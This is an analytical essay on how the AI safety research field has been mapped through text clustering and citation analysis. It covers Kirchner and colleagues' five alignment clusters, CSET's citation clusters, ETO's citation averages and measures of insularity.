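Under the frontier definition, AI safety looks like a field that was small until recently and is growing very fast. Lazar and Nelson (2023) call it a "young research program" in *AI safety on whose terms?*, a letter in *Science*. Under a broad definition, the field is older and has grown only slightly faster than AI research as a whole at the main conferences. The papers covered by the Zagreb study go back to 1985, and *AI Safety for Everyone* presents the field as a continuation of safety engineering in aviation, medicine and computing.

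The evidence for that longer history is mostly that AI safety research resembles work in older fields. *AI Safety for Everyone* points out that research on controlling agents under constraints is similar to control theory, and that defending models against attack is similar to cybersecurity. But two fields can arrive at similar problems separately, so citations from AI safety papers to older safety engineering would be better evidence that AI safety grew out of it.

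The definition also affects who counts as a founder of the field. Roytburg and Miller begin with Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who argues that superintelligence built with current methods would cause human extinction. In the broad account, the predecessors are engineers such as Nancy Leveson, who studied how complex systems fail. The definition also affects whom criticism of the field applies to. Silva draws on Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who trace the safety movement's ideas about intelligence to eugenics. Their criticism is aimed at a particular community and its philosophy, and would make little sense if applied to everyone who studies mislabelled data.

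The frontier definition is also narrower than *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the agenda that launched the technical field. The paper covered five topics: harmful side effects, reward hacking, scalable oversight, safe exploration, and robustness when conditions differ from those in training. Under Silva's rules, much of the research on the last two would now count as reliability or general machine learning. The paper might not count as safety research under ETO's broad definition, because it is a research agenda.

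## Grouping alignment texts by similarity

In *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022), Kirchner, Smith and colleagues used text clustering to map alignment research, which they define as work on ensuring that AI benefits people. They hoped to help newcomers navigate a field whose members publish ideas on forums, in newsletters and in recorded talks as well as in papers.

### What they collected

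| Source | Texts |
|---|---|
| Alignment Forum posts | 2,138 |
| Blogs and personal websites | 1,326 |
| arXiv papers on alignment | 707 |
| Wiki entries | 582 |
| Transcripts of talks and interviews | 494 |
| Newsletter summaries | 420 |
| Papers and reports not on arXiv | 372 |
| Books | 23 |

They also collected about 28,000 posts from the wider forum LessWrong, and papers from other fields for comparison. They started the list of arXiv papers with Riedel and Deibel's bibliography. They then added papers from two other lists (one of them Larks's 2021 review) and a newsletter, and some they had found themselves.

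The map uses only the Alignment Forum posts and the arXiv papers, because these sources were large, overlapped little and had a consistent format. It covers 2,845 texts, three-quarters of them forum posts. Annual output rose from fewer than 20 texts in 2017 to more than 400 by 2022. But the Alignment Forum only opened in 2018, so some of this growth may have come from people publishing there instead of elsewhere. Most authors had written fewer than five texts, while six had written more than 60 each.

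### From words to clusters

To compare texts, Kirchner and colleagues converted each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that works like coordinates, so that texts on similar subjects end up close together. They used SPECTER, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, which produces 768 numbers from a paper's title and abstract. Many forum posts have no abstract, so for those they used the first two to five paragraphs.

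A map with 768 dimensions can't be viewed directly, so Kirchner and colleagues used a second program, UMAP, to display the texts on a flat page. UMAP is designed to keep each text near its closest neighbours, so the drawing shows which texts are neighbours more reliably than it shows the distance between faraway groups. The clusters overlap slightly on the page because Kirchner and colleagues sorted the texts using all 768 numbers.

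They sorted the texts with k-means, a method that divides points into k groups, where k is a number the researcher chooses. The program starts with k provisional centres. It assigns each point to the nearest centre, then moves each centre to the average position of its points. It repeats these two steps until no point changes group.

Suppose there were six texts with two coordinates each: A (1, 1), B (2, 1), C (3, 4), D (7, 5), E (8, 7) and F (9, 6). With k = 2 and a poor start, in which the centres are at A and B, the program goes through these rounds:

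| Round | First centre | Second centre | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | A | B, C, D, E, F |
| 2 | (1, 1) | (5.8, 4.6) | A, B | C, D, E, F |
| 3 | (1.5, 1) | (6.75, 5.5) | A, B, C | D, E, F |
| 4 | (2, 2) | (8, 6) | A, B, C | D, E, F |

The program could also have divided the points into three or four groups. To choose the number of groups, k, researchers add up the squared distances from each point to the centre of its group. The lowest possible total in this example is 90 with one group, 12 with two, 4.5 with three and 1.5 with four. Adding groups always lowers the total, so researchers look for the bend in the curve, or "elbow", after which another group lowers it only a little. In this example the elbow is at two. Kirchner and colleagues put theirs at five, and acknowledge that the choice was partly subjective.

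### The five clusters

| Cluster | Texts | Subject | Most frequent authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alignment | 567 | Systems that act in an environment, usually trained by reinforcement learning | Sergey Levine (55), Pieter Abbeel (34), Anca Dragan (29) |
| Alignment foundations | 988 | Formal concepts for thinking about present and future AI | Stuart Armstrong (154), Scott Garrabrant (95), Abram Demski (94) |
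| Tool alignment | 593 | Systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models | Jacob Steinhardt (20), Dan Hendrycks (17), Evan Hubinger (14) |
| AI governance | 383 | The politics, economics and ethics of the transition to advanced AI | Daniel Kokotajlo (21), Allan Dafoe (19), Gordon Worley (11) |
| Value alignment | 670 | Working out what people want and keeping AI from acting against it | Stuart Armstrong (54), Steven Byrnes (32), Paul Christiano (29) |

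SPECTER's input did not include author names, yet most clusters have different leading authors. Armstrong is the exception and ranks among the top five authors in four clusters. The foundations cluster is the oldest part of the field and relies most on a few people. Its five most frequent authors have 444 authorship credits, which would be 45% of the cluster's texts if they had never written together. The same calculation gives 13% for tool alignment.

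Theoretical work (foundations, value alignment and governance) tended to appear on the Alignment Forum and applied work (agent and tool alignment) on arXiv, but there were many exceptions. The two applied clusters contain 1,160 texts, but the corpus has only 707 arXiv papers, so at least 39% of the applied texts would be forum posts.

That calculation depends on the printed sizes, which may be wrong. They add up to 3,201, which is 356 more than the 2,845 texts from the two sources, and Kirchner and colleagues don't explain the difference. Duplicate entries might account for it. Posts added later can't, because the map uses data collected in March 2022 and the newer version of the dataset was published in June. The sizes show that foundations was a large part of this corpus, but they aren't reliable enough to give precise shares.

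### The papers that seemed to be missing

When Kirchner and colleagues first charted the texts by year, the number of arXiv papers fell steeply after 2019 while forum posts kept increasing. The fall probably reflected gaps in the list of papers rather than a decline in paper writing. Riedel and Deibel's bibliography ended in 2020, and later additions had not caught up with the papers published afterwards.

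To find the missing papers, Kirchner and colleagues trained a logistic regression classifier on SPECTER embeddings. The positive examples were the 707 alignment papers, and the negative examples were 1,679 other arXiv papers that those 707 had cited. They used 80% of the papers for training and the rest for testing.

The classifier scored an AUC ("area under the curve") of 0.75 on the test papers. This is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen alignment paper a higher score than a randomly chosen cited paper, so it put about a quarter of such pairs in the wrong order. Guessing would achieve 0.5 and a perfect classifier 1. The test was hard because the papers that alignment researchers cite are often close to alignment research themselves. The classifier also rejected 1,000 papers on quantum physics, which was a much easier task.

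Kirchner and colleagues then scored the papers in cs.AI, arXiv's artificial intelligence section, and kept those above 75%. This added 4,621 papers, six and a half times as many as they started with. In the new chart, arXiv papers increased as fast as forum posts.

They were right that the decline was spurious, but the size of the recovery is uncertain. They chose the 75% cutoff after looking at how forum posts scored and inspecting some papers, and did not report what share of the 4,621 papers were about alignment. AI research was growing quickly in those years, so a classifier that accepted a constant fraction of unrelated papers would have accepted more papers each year even if the amount of alignment research had stayed the same. The percentage of cs.AI papers accepted in each year would have shown whether alignment research was growing faster than the rest of cs.AI.

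The choice of arXiv section also affects which papers are included. Kirchner and colleagues say that most alignment papers on arXiv appear in cs.AI. In *AI Safety Landscape*, the GitHub user moiri-gamboni later limited a clustering project to that section and called this a "major mistake", because many safety papers, including a founding paper of research on AI control, appear only under machine learning (cs.LG).

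### How unbiased the clusters are

Kirchner and colleagues call their clustering "unbiased". They didn't define the topics in advance, and k-means produced much the same groups on each run. But runs that agree can still all reflect the choices made beforehand.

The choice of sources probably had the largest effect. Foundations was the largest cluster, but three-quarters of the texts came from one forum, and a short post counted as much as a long paper. In Silva's conference data, the closest topic, agent foundations, makes up under 2% of safety papers. Kirchner and colleagues thought a strong bias was unlikely because people often announce or repost blog articles and reports on the forum. This reduces the bias against blogs, but not against researchers who publish only at conferences and never appeared on the lists.

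The forum's style of writing may also have affected the result. SPECTER's developers designed it for scientific abstracts, and the opening paragraphs of a forum post read quite differently. Two texts on the same problem could therefore end up in different clusters because one was a paper and the other a post. This may have happened with the agent and value alignment clusters. The value alignment cluster is supposed to cover human preferences, yet "preference", "demonstration" and "inverse reinforcement" (a method of inferring goals from behaviour) are common words in the agent alignment cluster. The leading authors in the agent alignment cluster are university researchers who write papers, while those in the value alignment cluster are known for their forum posts. Clustering the two sources separately would show how much of the split between theory and applied work remains within each.

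SPECTER has its own bias, which comes from its training. Its developers gave it papers in sets of three and adjusted it until each paper's numbers were closer to those of a paper it cited than to those of a paper it didn't cite. SPECTER can place a new text without citation data, but its measure of similarity comes from who cites whom across science. A citation map that matched these clusters would therefore be weaker confirmation than it seemed.

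Kirchner and colleagues named the clusters themselves after seeing which researchers wrote the most in each one, then compared the names with the most common words. In the appendix, they call agent alignment "reinforcement learning" and tool alignment "language modeling". The appendix names describe the technology in the texts, while "tool alignment" adds the theory that language models are tools and not agents.

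To check whether the five groups would hold up with more data, they redrew the map with the papers the classifier had found. The original clusters stayed in separate regions, and the new papers filled some of the gap between foundations and agent alignment. But they didn't run k-means again. They coloured the old texts by their original clusters and left the new papers grey. Since there were more new papers than old texts, a new run could have produced quite different groups.

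### Maps made since the arrival of chatbots

Treating a language model as a tool that turns one text into another was reasonable in 2022. Since then, companies have trained chat models with reinforcement learning and connected them to browsers and other software, so a single system can belong to both agent and tool alignment. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) nevertheless adopts the five clusters. It places the alignment of language models, scalable oversight and interpretability under tool alignment, which would put most recent conference papers on safety into one of the five groups. It also lists one paper on adversarial training under both agent and tool alignment. Reusing the categories shows that they are convenient, but doesn't test whether a program would produce the same clusters again.

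Nobody seems to have published that test on forum posts and papers written since ChatGPT's release. The closest work is *AI Safety Pipeline & Visualisation*, software that uses a newer version of SPECTER and, in its worked example, k-means with eight groups. It covers only arXiv, and its documentation includes no results.

Maps of other texts show different groups. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh drew a network of terms that occur together in the titles and abstracts of peer-reviewed papers, and found four clusters. The largest concerns people, health and society, including trust, accountability and safety assurance. Another covers reinforcement learning for controlling physical systems, which resembles agent alignment, and another covers cybersecurity. None of the four corresponds to alignment foundations, which is unsurprising in a corpus without forum posts. Gyevnár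 and Kasirzadeh cite the clusters as evidence that AI safety continues older safety engineering, but Kirchner's map alone could equally support the conclusion that the field grew out of decision theory.

For *AI Safety Landscape*, moiri-gamboni clustered 112,313 cs.AI papers with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that groups papers in dense regions of the data and leaves the rest unassigned. It found 153 clusters and left 49.6% of the papers ungrouped. K-means would have put each of those papers in a group, whether or not it fitted.

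A language model then read the ten papers nearest each cluster's centre, named the cluster and rated its relevance to safety. Safe reinforcement learning scored 1.00 and the jailbreaking of language models 0.95. But route planning for self-driving cars scored 0.90, and diagnosing heart disease from electrocardiograms scored 0.80, the same as explainable AI. No cluster covered existential risk. Searching a whole section of arXiv avoids choosing safety papers in advance, but it still requires deciding which clusters count, and the model used a very broad idea of safety.

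In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used clustering only for a first look at their 1,780 safety papers and 1,770 ethics papers. They found it too coarse for comparing particular risks and remedies, so they developed detailed categories and labelled the papers with them. Unlike k-means, this method lets a paper belong to several categories. The table matches their counts for safety remedies with the five clusters, but only approximately.

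| Cluster in 2022 | Nearest categories in the later study |
|---|---|
| Agent alignment | Robust and risk-averse reinforcement learning (105), constrained and risk-averse reinforcement learning (97) |
| Alignment foundations | Mathematical foundations (145), decision theory (74), formal theory of corrigibility (32) |
| Tool alignment | Out-of-distribution generalisation (217), automated interpretability (119), circuit analysis (66) |
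| AI governance | Risk assessments and audits (150), capability thresholds and red lines (39) |
| Value alignment | Reward modelling and inverse reinforcement learning (122), normative work on values and corrigibility (81), training on human or AI feedback (78) |

All five subjects still appear, but tool alignment now looks like several fields. Interpretability and robustness each have their own top-level category, and the science of evaluation, with 203 papers, fits none of the five clusters well. Foundations is well represented partly because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected papers from organisations that specialise in it, such as MIRI and the Center on Long-Term Risk.

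They also used embeddings to measure whether safety and ethics texts were becoming more alike. Over the years, safety abstracts moved closer to the average ethics abstract, but ethics abstracts did not move similarly towards safety. This could mean that safety researchers are taking up questions from ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest that AI writing tools may instead be making all scientific prose sound the same. The trend could also come from a change in their own sources, since every safety paper from after 2023 came from the labs and researchers they had added. Measuring the trend within one lab's papers would remove that problem.

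The boundary between technical and social questions has been just as hard to fix. Kirchner and colleagues had a single governance cluster, containing about an eighth of the texts. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) divides 497 alignment papers into 206 purely technical ones and 291 sociotechnical ones, which also consider the people and institutions around an AI system. It finds topics with an older method that needs no language model. The method gives a word more weight in a paper if it appears often there and in few other papers, then looks for sets of words that tend to have high weights together. Here too, the researcher sets the number of topics. Annotators also recorded each paper's alignment target, meaning what AI should be aligned with. They marked 69 papers as "underspecified" because they found no clear target, and recorded safety as the target of 62.

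Some people who map the field have gone back to sorting by hand. *Methodology*, which describes how a team compiled a 2025 review of technical safety research, reports that automated clustering gave results that were not very good. The team also asked a language model to revise the previous year's categories, with no more success. It then divided about 70 research agendas among its members and let a paper appear under more than one. The team changed the top-level division from control and understanding to "black-box" and "white-box" methods, which differ in whether researchers look inside the model, and expects to revise the categories again. Language models can still produce categories quickly. *LLM Taxonomy Generator for Research* uses one to build a whole hierarchy of safety topics, but warns that the keywords used to find the papers probably biased the selection.

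The five clusters are therefore still subjects people write about, but there is little evidence that they remain the field's natural divisions. The distinction between agents and tools is the most dated. Foundations is the hardest cluster to judge, because most later maps leave out the forum where that work appeared. However, *A genealogy of AI safety* finds independent signs of decline. It records few events in agent foundations after 2021 and only one in 2024, when MIRI turned from research to communications and policy. Over a similar period, its keyword count of arXiv papers on mechanistic interpretability rose from about 34 in 2020 to 657 in 2025.

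Repeating the 2022 method would require an up-to-date collection of forum posts and papers. Volunteers still maintain an expanded version of Kirchner's dataset, but its main maintainer wrote in the comments on *I Had Claude Read Every AI Safety Paper Since 2020* that the public copy was out of date.

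## Citations between safety papers and other research

Reference lists can show which papers are part of the same discussion, whether ideas pass from safety research into mainstream machine learning or the other way, and how much attention a paper receives. They are better evidence of who reads whom than a map based on wording, like the one Kirchner and colleagues drew, because researchers can describe the same problem in similar words without having read each other.

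*We are Who We Cite* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2023) treats citations as only a rough indicator of influence, because some references matter far more to a paper than others. Riedel and Deibel, who collected citation counts for their bibliography, warned that the counts measure at best how much a paper is discussed, not how important it is, just as the most discussed topics on Twitter aren't the most important ones.

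Citation records also contain errors, and papers published outside the usual venues seem especially prone to them. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) describes a 2019 paper on safe exploration that OpenAI published on its own website. Someone cited it with the wrong arXiv number, and hundreds of later citations repeated the mistake. A database that matches references by arXiv number could credit all of them to a different paper. Google Scholar also listed a nonexistent paper on jailbreaking, which other authors have cited.

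### Measuring insularity

The simplest measure of insularity is the share of a group's references that go to other papers in the group. Wahle and colleagues calculated this share for about 77,000 papers on natural language processing and found that it rose from 5% in 1980 to 20% in 2000 and 40% in 2020. They took this as a sign of growing insularity, but a bigger field also has more of its own work to cite. By 2022 the share for natural language processing had risen only to the average of the 23 broad fields they compared.

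Dividing the actual share by the share expected by chance adjusts for size. The expected share comes from a null model, a version of the data in which authors pick their references at random. The table below uses invented data for 2,000 AI papers with ten references each.

| Citing papers | References to safety papers | References to other AI papers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (100 papers) | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
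| Other AI (1,900 papers) | 190 | 18,810 | 19,000 |

Safety authors send 40% of their references to other safety papers. These are only 5% of the corpus, so authors choosing blindly would send 5%, and

insularity = actual inside share ÷ expected inside share = 0.40 ÷ 0.05 = 8.

The other authors send 99% of their references to papers in their own group, but this mostly reflects the group's size. It makes up 95% of the corpus, so its ratio is only 1.04.

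In the same example, safety authors and other AI authors cite each other less often than chance would predict, and the shortfall is larger for the other AI authors. Safety authors cite the rest of AI at 0.63 times the expected rate (60% against 95%), while the other authors cite safety at only 0.2 times the expected rate (1% against 5%).

A ratio of 8 doesn't prove that safety research is isolated. Every specialism cites itself more than chance predicts, because its papers are relevant to one another, and Wahle and colleagues found this in all 23 fields they studied. The maximum possible ratio also depends on a group's size, falling from 20 for a group with 5% of the papers to 2 for a group with half of them. A comparison with other specialisms of about the same size would show whether safety research is unusually closed.

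Research on industry funding shows why the comparison matters. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) studied about 49,800 papers from ten AI conferences. Their Citation Preference Ratio compares actual with expected citations for each type of funding, much as above. Using a related measure of insularity, they found that industry-funded papers cite other industry-funded papers about two percentage points more than average. They describe industry-funded research as increasingly insular, but by the same measure, papers with public or charitable funding and papers with no funding were more insular.

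The choice between a raw share and a ratio can reverse a trend. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, examined 106,622 conference papers from 2000 to 2024 and concluded that five subfields of AI, including language processing, had become less dependent on their own literature. Safety research was not one of the five. This conclusion and the seemingly contradictory one from Wahle and colleagues could both be right. If a field grew from 1% to 20% of all papers while the share of its citations going to its own papers rose from 5% to 40%, the ratio of the second share to the first would fall from 5 to 2.

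### How CSET found eight clusters

The main attempt to locate safety research through citations is a February 2022 CSET brief by Helen Toner and Ashwin Acharya. They used CSET's Map of Science, which groups the world's research papers into clusters based on citations.

Toner and Acharya looked for safety research on robustness, interpretability and reward learning. Reward learning covers ways for a machine to work out what people want, for example by watching them, instead of following a goal written by a programmer. They didn't regard these three areas as the whole of technical safety research, and they left out legal, political and social research.

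Their search had four steps:

1. They took keywords from three overviews of safety research and the papers cited there. The list included "adversarial example", "interpretability", "inverse reinforcement learning" and "corrigibility". They left out terms that they considered too widely used, such as "distributional shift".
2. They found 42 clusters in which at least 5% of the papers contained a keyword and at least half were about AI.
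3. They read 20 to 30 titles from each cluster and discarded those on other subjects, such as spelling correction and electronic health records. This left 13.
4. They read the titles and abstracts of a random sample from each of the 13, and dropped every cluster in which less than 40% of the papers seemed relevant. Eight remained, with 15,197 papers.

A cluster can qualify even if most of its papers use none of the keywords, so this method finds relevant work that a keyword search alone would miss. Toner and Acharya also tried Chinese translations of their keywords but found no further clusters.

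| Area | Subject of the cluster | Papers | Relevant (±10 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Adversarial examples | 4,406 | 96% |
| Robustness | Adversarial examples, data poisoning and hidden triggers | 967 | 82% |
| Robustness | Testing and verification | 781 | 79% |
| Interpretability | Understanding neural networks and other models | 3,521 | 86% |
| Interpretability | Extracting decision rules from neural networks | 1,483 | 79% |
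| Reward learning | Robots learning from and working with people | 2,252 | 68% |
| Reward learning | Inferring goals from behaviour and feedback | 1,352 | 81% or 56% |
| Reward learning | People training robots | 435 | 62% or 59% |

The last two clusters have two figures each because the main text and the appendix give different percentages. The difference is trivial for the smaller cluster, but the larger cluster's figures, 81% and 56%, are well outside each other's margin of error. Both exceed the 40% threshold, so the cluster qualifies either way. The choice of figure mainly affects reward learning, where about 72% of the papers are relevant according to the main text and 63% according to the appendix.

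For comparison, Toner and Acharya counted all the clusters in which more than half the papers were about AI, and found nearly 2,000 clusters with over 1.9 million papers. The eight safety clusters hold 0.8% of those papers, so Toner and Acharya concluded that safety may make up less than 1% of AI research. Counting only the relevant papers in the eight clusters would give between 12,400 and 12,700, or roughly 0.7%.

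That is a rough lower estimate. It leaves out relevant papers scattered across other clusters and topics outside the three areas. Dropping five clusters at the last step can't have made much difference, since the published percentages imply that they contained only about 530 relevant papers. A bigger problem is that both totals cover all years. The robustness clusters contain almost no papers from before 2014 and grew rapidly only from about 2017, whereas AI research is decades older, so safety's share of the papers published in 2020 must have been higher than its share of the whole collection. ETO's later estimate of 2% covers only recent years and also includes research on bias, so the two figures are compatible.

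### What the clusters suggest about isolation

Research on adversarial examples is the most clearly defined of the three areas. Its main cluster deals with almost nothing else, and the two most cited papers in the robustness clusters introduced the idea in 2014 and 2015. In the first, researchers changed photographs of a school bus and a white dog so slightly that nobody would notice, and their program classified both as ostriches with high confidence.

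The keywords may exaggerate how much this topic dominates robustness research. The list included "adversarial example", "adversarial learning" and "machine learning security", but Toner and Acharya had excluded "distributional shift", the standard term for failures in unfamiliar conditions. The size of the largest cluster doesn't depend on the keywords, but a cluster on ordinary failures could have gone unnoticed.

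All three reward learning clusters belong to research on how people and robots interact, and their most cited work is a 2009 survey of robots that learn from demonstrations. This could mean either that safety researchers are well integrated into robotics or that the search had simply found roboticists. Toner and Acharya leaned towards the second view because they thought much of the work had other aims, such as making robots more responsive to individual users. They were also unsure whether to count learning from demonstrations at all.

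The strongest sign of separation is a cluster of 1,268 papers on the future of AI that didn't meet Toner and Acharya's criteria. It includes philosophical writing on AI risk, superintelligence and public opinion, together with a little technical safety research. They judged 41% of the papers relevant to safety, enough to pass their relevance test, but fewer than half were AI papers, so they described the cluster in an appendix. Including it would raise the safety clusters' share only from 0.8% to 0.9%.

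The cluster's four most cited works, in order, are:

- *The Singularity Is Near*, the 2005 book in which Ray Kurzweil predicted that machines would surpass human intelligence within decades
- *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 technical agenda
- *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book
- *Mind Children*, a 1988 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec

AI researchers wrote *Concrete Problems* for other AI researchers, yet in the citation map it was closer to popular and philosophical books than to the thousands of papers on adversarial examples or reward learning. In 2021, then, writing about AI risk was largely separate from technical research on two of the main safety problems, even though one agenda covered both.

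It is harder to say how separate they were. The map puts each paper in only one cluster, even if the paper has several audiences. A commenter on *What holds AI safety together?*, a forum post about co-authorship, said that about 5,000 papers had cited *Concrete Problems*. That is four times the size of the 2021 cluster, and although the cluster will have grown since, many of the citing papers are probably outside it. Papers that cite the same work also don't necessarily share an interest. Toner and Acharya suspected that many authors cited Moravec only for the observation that tasks people find easy, such as walking, are hard for computers.

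A topic can have its own cluster without being isolated. There are nearly 2,000 AI clusters, averaging about 950 papers each, so most established topics must have one. Calculating an insularity ratio would require figures for how many references cross between clusters, which the brief doesn't include.

These findings are also old. CSET rebuilt its map in August 2021, before the brief came out, and the original clusters no longer exist, though Toner and Acharya list the closest match for each. Both the rebuild and the brief predate ChatGPT. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* found that adversarial robustness has since lost its lead at the main conferences. Papers on reward learning may no longer be grouped mainly with robotics, now that researchers use human feedback to train chatbots.

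### How much attention safety articles receive

ETO found that AI safety articles were cited more on average than AI articles overall, which may suggest that other researchers do not ignore safety research. In its first edition of results, for 2017 to 2022, ETO reported an average of 33 citations per safety article, compared with 16 for all AI articles. For 2018 to 2023, the averages were 28 and 16.

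These averages are means, so a few highly cited papers can affect them greatly. The first edition's 30,000 safety articles had about 510,000 more citations than they would have had at the AI average. Around 50 articles with 10,000 citations each, fewer than one in 500 of the safety articles, could account for the whole difference.

ETO's newer figures show that citations are unevenly distributed. In the current *Research Almanac*, the 11,829 safety articles with American authors average 48.1 citations. The 1,643 of them that ETO lists in the most cited tenth worldwide average 235.3. These 14% of the American articles have about 68% of the citations, and the rest average 18. The typical article probably has fewer. Uneven distributions are normal in AI research. In Gnewuch and Ruas's data, industry-funded papers had a mean of 304 citations and a median of 86, while papers without funding had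 a mean of 49 and a median of 10.

Age affects citation counts too, since older papers have had longer to collect citations. This probably puts safety articles at a disadvantage in this comparison. If both safety and AI research grew steadily, ETO's growth rates imply that the safety articles in its first edition were about four months younger on average than AI articles as a whole. Age might also help explain the fall from 33 to 28, because the second edition dropped the articles from 2017 and added many from 2023.

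ETO's broad definition matters more because it includes explainability, robustness and fairness, which interest many people who have never thought about losing control of an AI system. Riedel and Deibel noticed the same effect in their rankings, where borderline safety papers, such as those on interpretability or self-driving cars, could dominate because they had wider audiences. ETO's average therefore can't show whether research on misalignment gets much attention.

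The comparison group may also be unfair. ETO's AI articles include much applied research, which might attract fewer citations than conference papers on general methods. Nationality could also contribute to the difference, since ETO found that Chinese authors are less common in safety than in AI research overall, and American safety articles have more citations on average than Chinese or Indian ones. Comparing safety papers with other papers from the same conference and year would remove much of this bias.

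Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *From Insights to Actions*, used the Citation Success Index, which is the probability that a random paper from one group has more citations than a random paper from another group published in the same year. A handful of famous papers could double a group's mean citations but leave its index close to 50%. The study found that an interpretability paper published at the main language-processing conferences in 2023 had a 57.1% chance of being cited more than a machine-translation paper, a modest advantage.

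### Who cites safety research

A safety paper could have hundreds of citations and still be isolated from other research, if they all came from other safety papers. Ruling this out requires knowing where the citations come from, which few researchers have tried to find out. Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship instead. *What holds AI safety together?*, a paper by social scientists, also used co-authorship. The social scientists had seriously considered using citations but found no convincing way to adjust the counts for time in a fast-moving field of posts and preprints. They also thought citations were harder to interpret than joint papers.

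Mosbach and colleagues come closest to measuring the flow of citations between safety papers and other research. They collected every paper from the language-processing conferences ACL and EMNLP between 2018 and 2023, then added the papers these cited and the papers that cited them, for a total of 185,384. They sorted the added papers by topic using a classifier trained on the conferences' own subject labels.

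Most citations to interpretability papers came from papers on other topics, especially efficiency, machine learning and large language models. Interpretability papers were also the second most connected in the network, after papers on large language models.

Interpretability papers get most of their citations from outside the topic, which is good evidence that the research reaches other language researchers. The topic may still be insular, because it is one of many at these conferences, and authors who chose references without regard to topic would also give it mostly outside citations. Other topics had similar proportions, which suggests that interpretability is about as open as they are. Classification errors complicate this comparison, because they blur the boundaries between topics and tend to make each one look less insular. On two test sets, the classifier correctly judged whether a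 paper belonged to interpretability 78% and 88% of the time.

To check what the citations meant, Mosbach and colleagues also read hundreds of papers and surveyed 138 language researchers and practitioners, most of whom did not work on interpretability. Of those who did not work on it, 60% said it gave them research ideas. Many new methods built on interpretability findings, but the most influential papers on other topics cited those findings without depending on them, so a steady flow of citations can exaggerate influence.

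Their definition covers any paper that mainly tries to understand how language systems behave, and many of the researchers who write such papers may have no particular interest in AI risk. The newer research on mechanistic interpretability could follow a different pattern. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, language researchers complain that newcomers to the subject avoid the established venues and "rediscover" existing methods. The article also quotes a 2023 forum post by the AI professor David Krueger, who had asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish at machine-learning conferences. Some answered that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them.

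The evidence for this complaint is anecdotal, but citation counts could test it. If the complaint is fair, papers by the newcomers should cite the earlier language-processing research less often than other papers on the same methods do. Counting where safety papers appear isn't an adequate test, because conference counts such as Silva's leave out people who never submit to those conferences, and two papers can appear at the same conference without citing each other.

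Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh have the best evidence on citations between safety and ethics. They had a language model read the full text of 3,536 papers and record whether each referred to the other field. It found no references in 60% of the safety papers and 75% of the ethics papers, and most of those it did find were passing mentions.

The model also scored how deeply each paper discussed the other field and how far it combined the two fields' concerns. Only 163 papers (4.6%) scored highly on either. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh divided these into three groups:

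| Relationship to the other field | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Combines both fields' concerns and discusses the other field in depth | 2.1% | 1.2% |
| Combines both fields' concerns without discussing the other field in depth | 2.7% | 1.4% |
| Discusses the other field in depth but mainly to reject its approach | 0.3% | 1.5% |

Safety authors were more likely to mention ethics than ethics authors were to mention safety, and ethics authors were more likely to criticize the other field. One of the cited critics argues that worrying about loss of control assumes AI systems work better than they often do.

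The scores were hard to assign. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 of the papers themselves, their agreement with the model was only moderate for depth of discussion (kappa 0.48) and lower for combining concerns (0.38). Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their scores, but their judgements were then no longer independent of the model's. They checked only 100 of the papers that the model put in neither high-scoring category, so they could easily have missed some that belonged in the table.

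The percentages also have no baseline, and a low rate of citation between two specialisms could be normal. An author who tests a hiring program for gender bias, for example, may have no reason to mention reward hacking. The two fields do connect on shared subjects such as reward modelling, which means teaching a system what people value. About a quarter of the papers in the table's top row and over a third of those in the bottom row deal with reward modelling, compared with only a tenth of the remaining papers.

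However, none of the papers in those two rows is about robustness to attack, while roughly a fifth of the remaining papers are. A definition of safety that left out robustness would therefore make safety researchers look somewhat more engaged with ethics.

### Forum posts and company research

Nobody seems to have measured how often academic papers cite alignment research on forums, though some do. A commenter on *Google Scholar is now listing some EA Forum posts* thought the posts had appeared in the index because academics, including the commenter, had cited them. *Citability of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum* complained that the sites offered no easy way to cite posts. If people cite posts in inconsistent formats, or only as a link in a footnote, citation databases will miss many of them. A low count could therefore reflect either poor records or a lack of academic readers.

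No one has published figures on the references in papers by individual AI companies' safety teams either. Riedel and Deibel counted the citations each safety organisation received but did not break them down by source. Gnewuch and Ruas's comparison of funding types comes closer, but its data end in 2022 and cover AI papers of every kind. They also point out that OpenAI and some other companies publish mostly outside the conferences.

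Citations to company research need particular care because many refer to a tool. Researchers often cite the paper that introduced PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library from Meta, only because they used the library. Similarly, a paper that tests a chatbot may cite the company's report to identify the model, without taking any ideas from the company's safety research.

### A study that would measure the flow

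Most of the data needed already exist. ETO has released its safety labels for articles in OpenAlex, which also records references, and both conference studies from 2026 sorted papers using a frontier definition. A researcher could add forum posts from the collection that Kirchner and colleagues started and search the full text of papers for links to them. The researcher would first have to merge preprints and conference versions of the same paper, or the same citation could count twice.

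The basic result would be a table for each year, like the invented one above, with separate rows and columns for safety papers, forum posts, ethics papers and the rest of machine learning. The null model should be stricter than random choice. It could shuffle references only among cited papers of the same age and popularity, so that the effect of a famous paper or a recent surge in publishing wouldn't be mistaken for a preference. AI papers receive the most citations two years after publication, according to Gnewuch and Ruas, so counting only the citations each paper receives in its first three years would make comparisons between older and newer work fairer.

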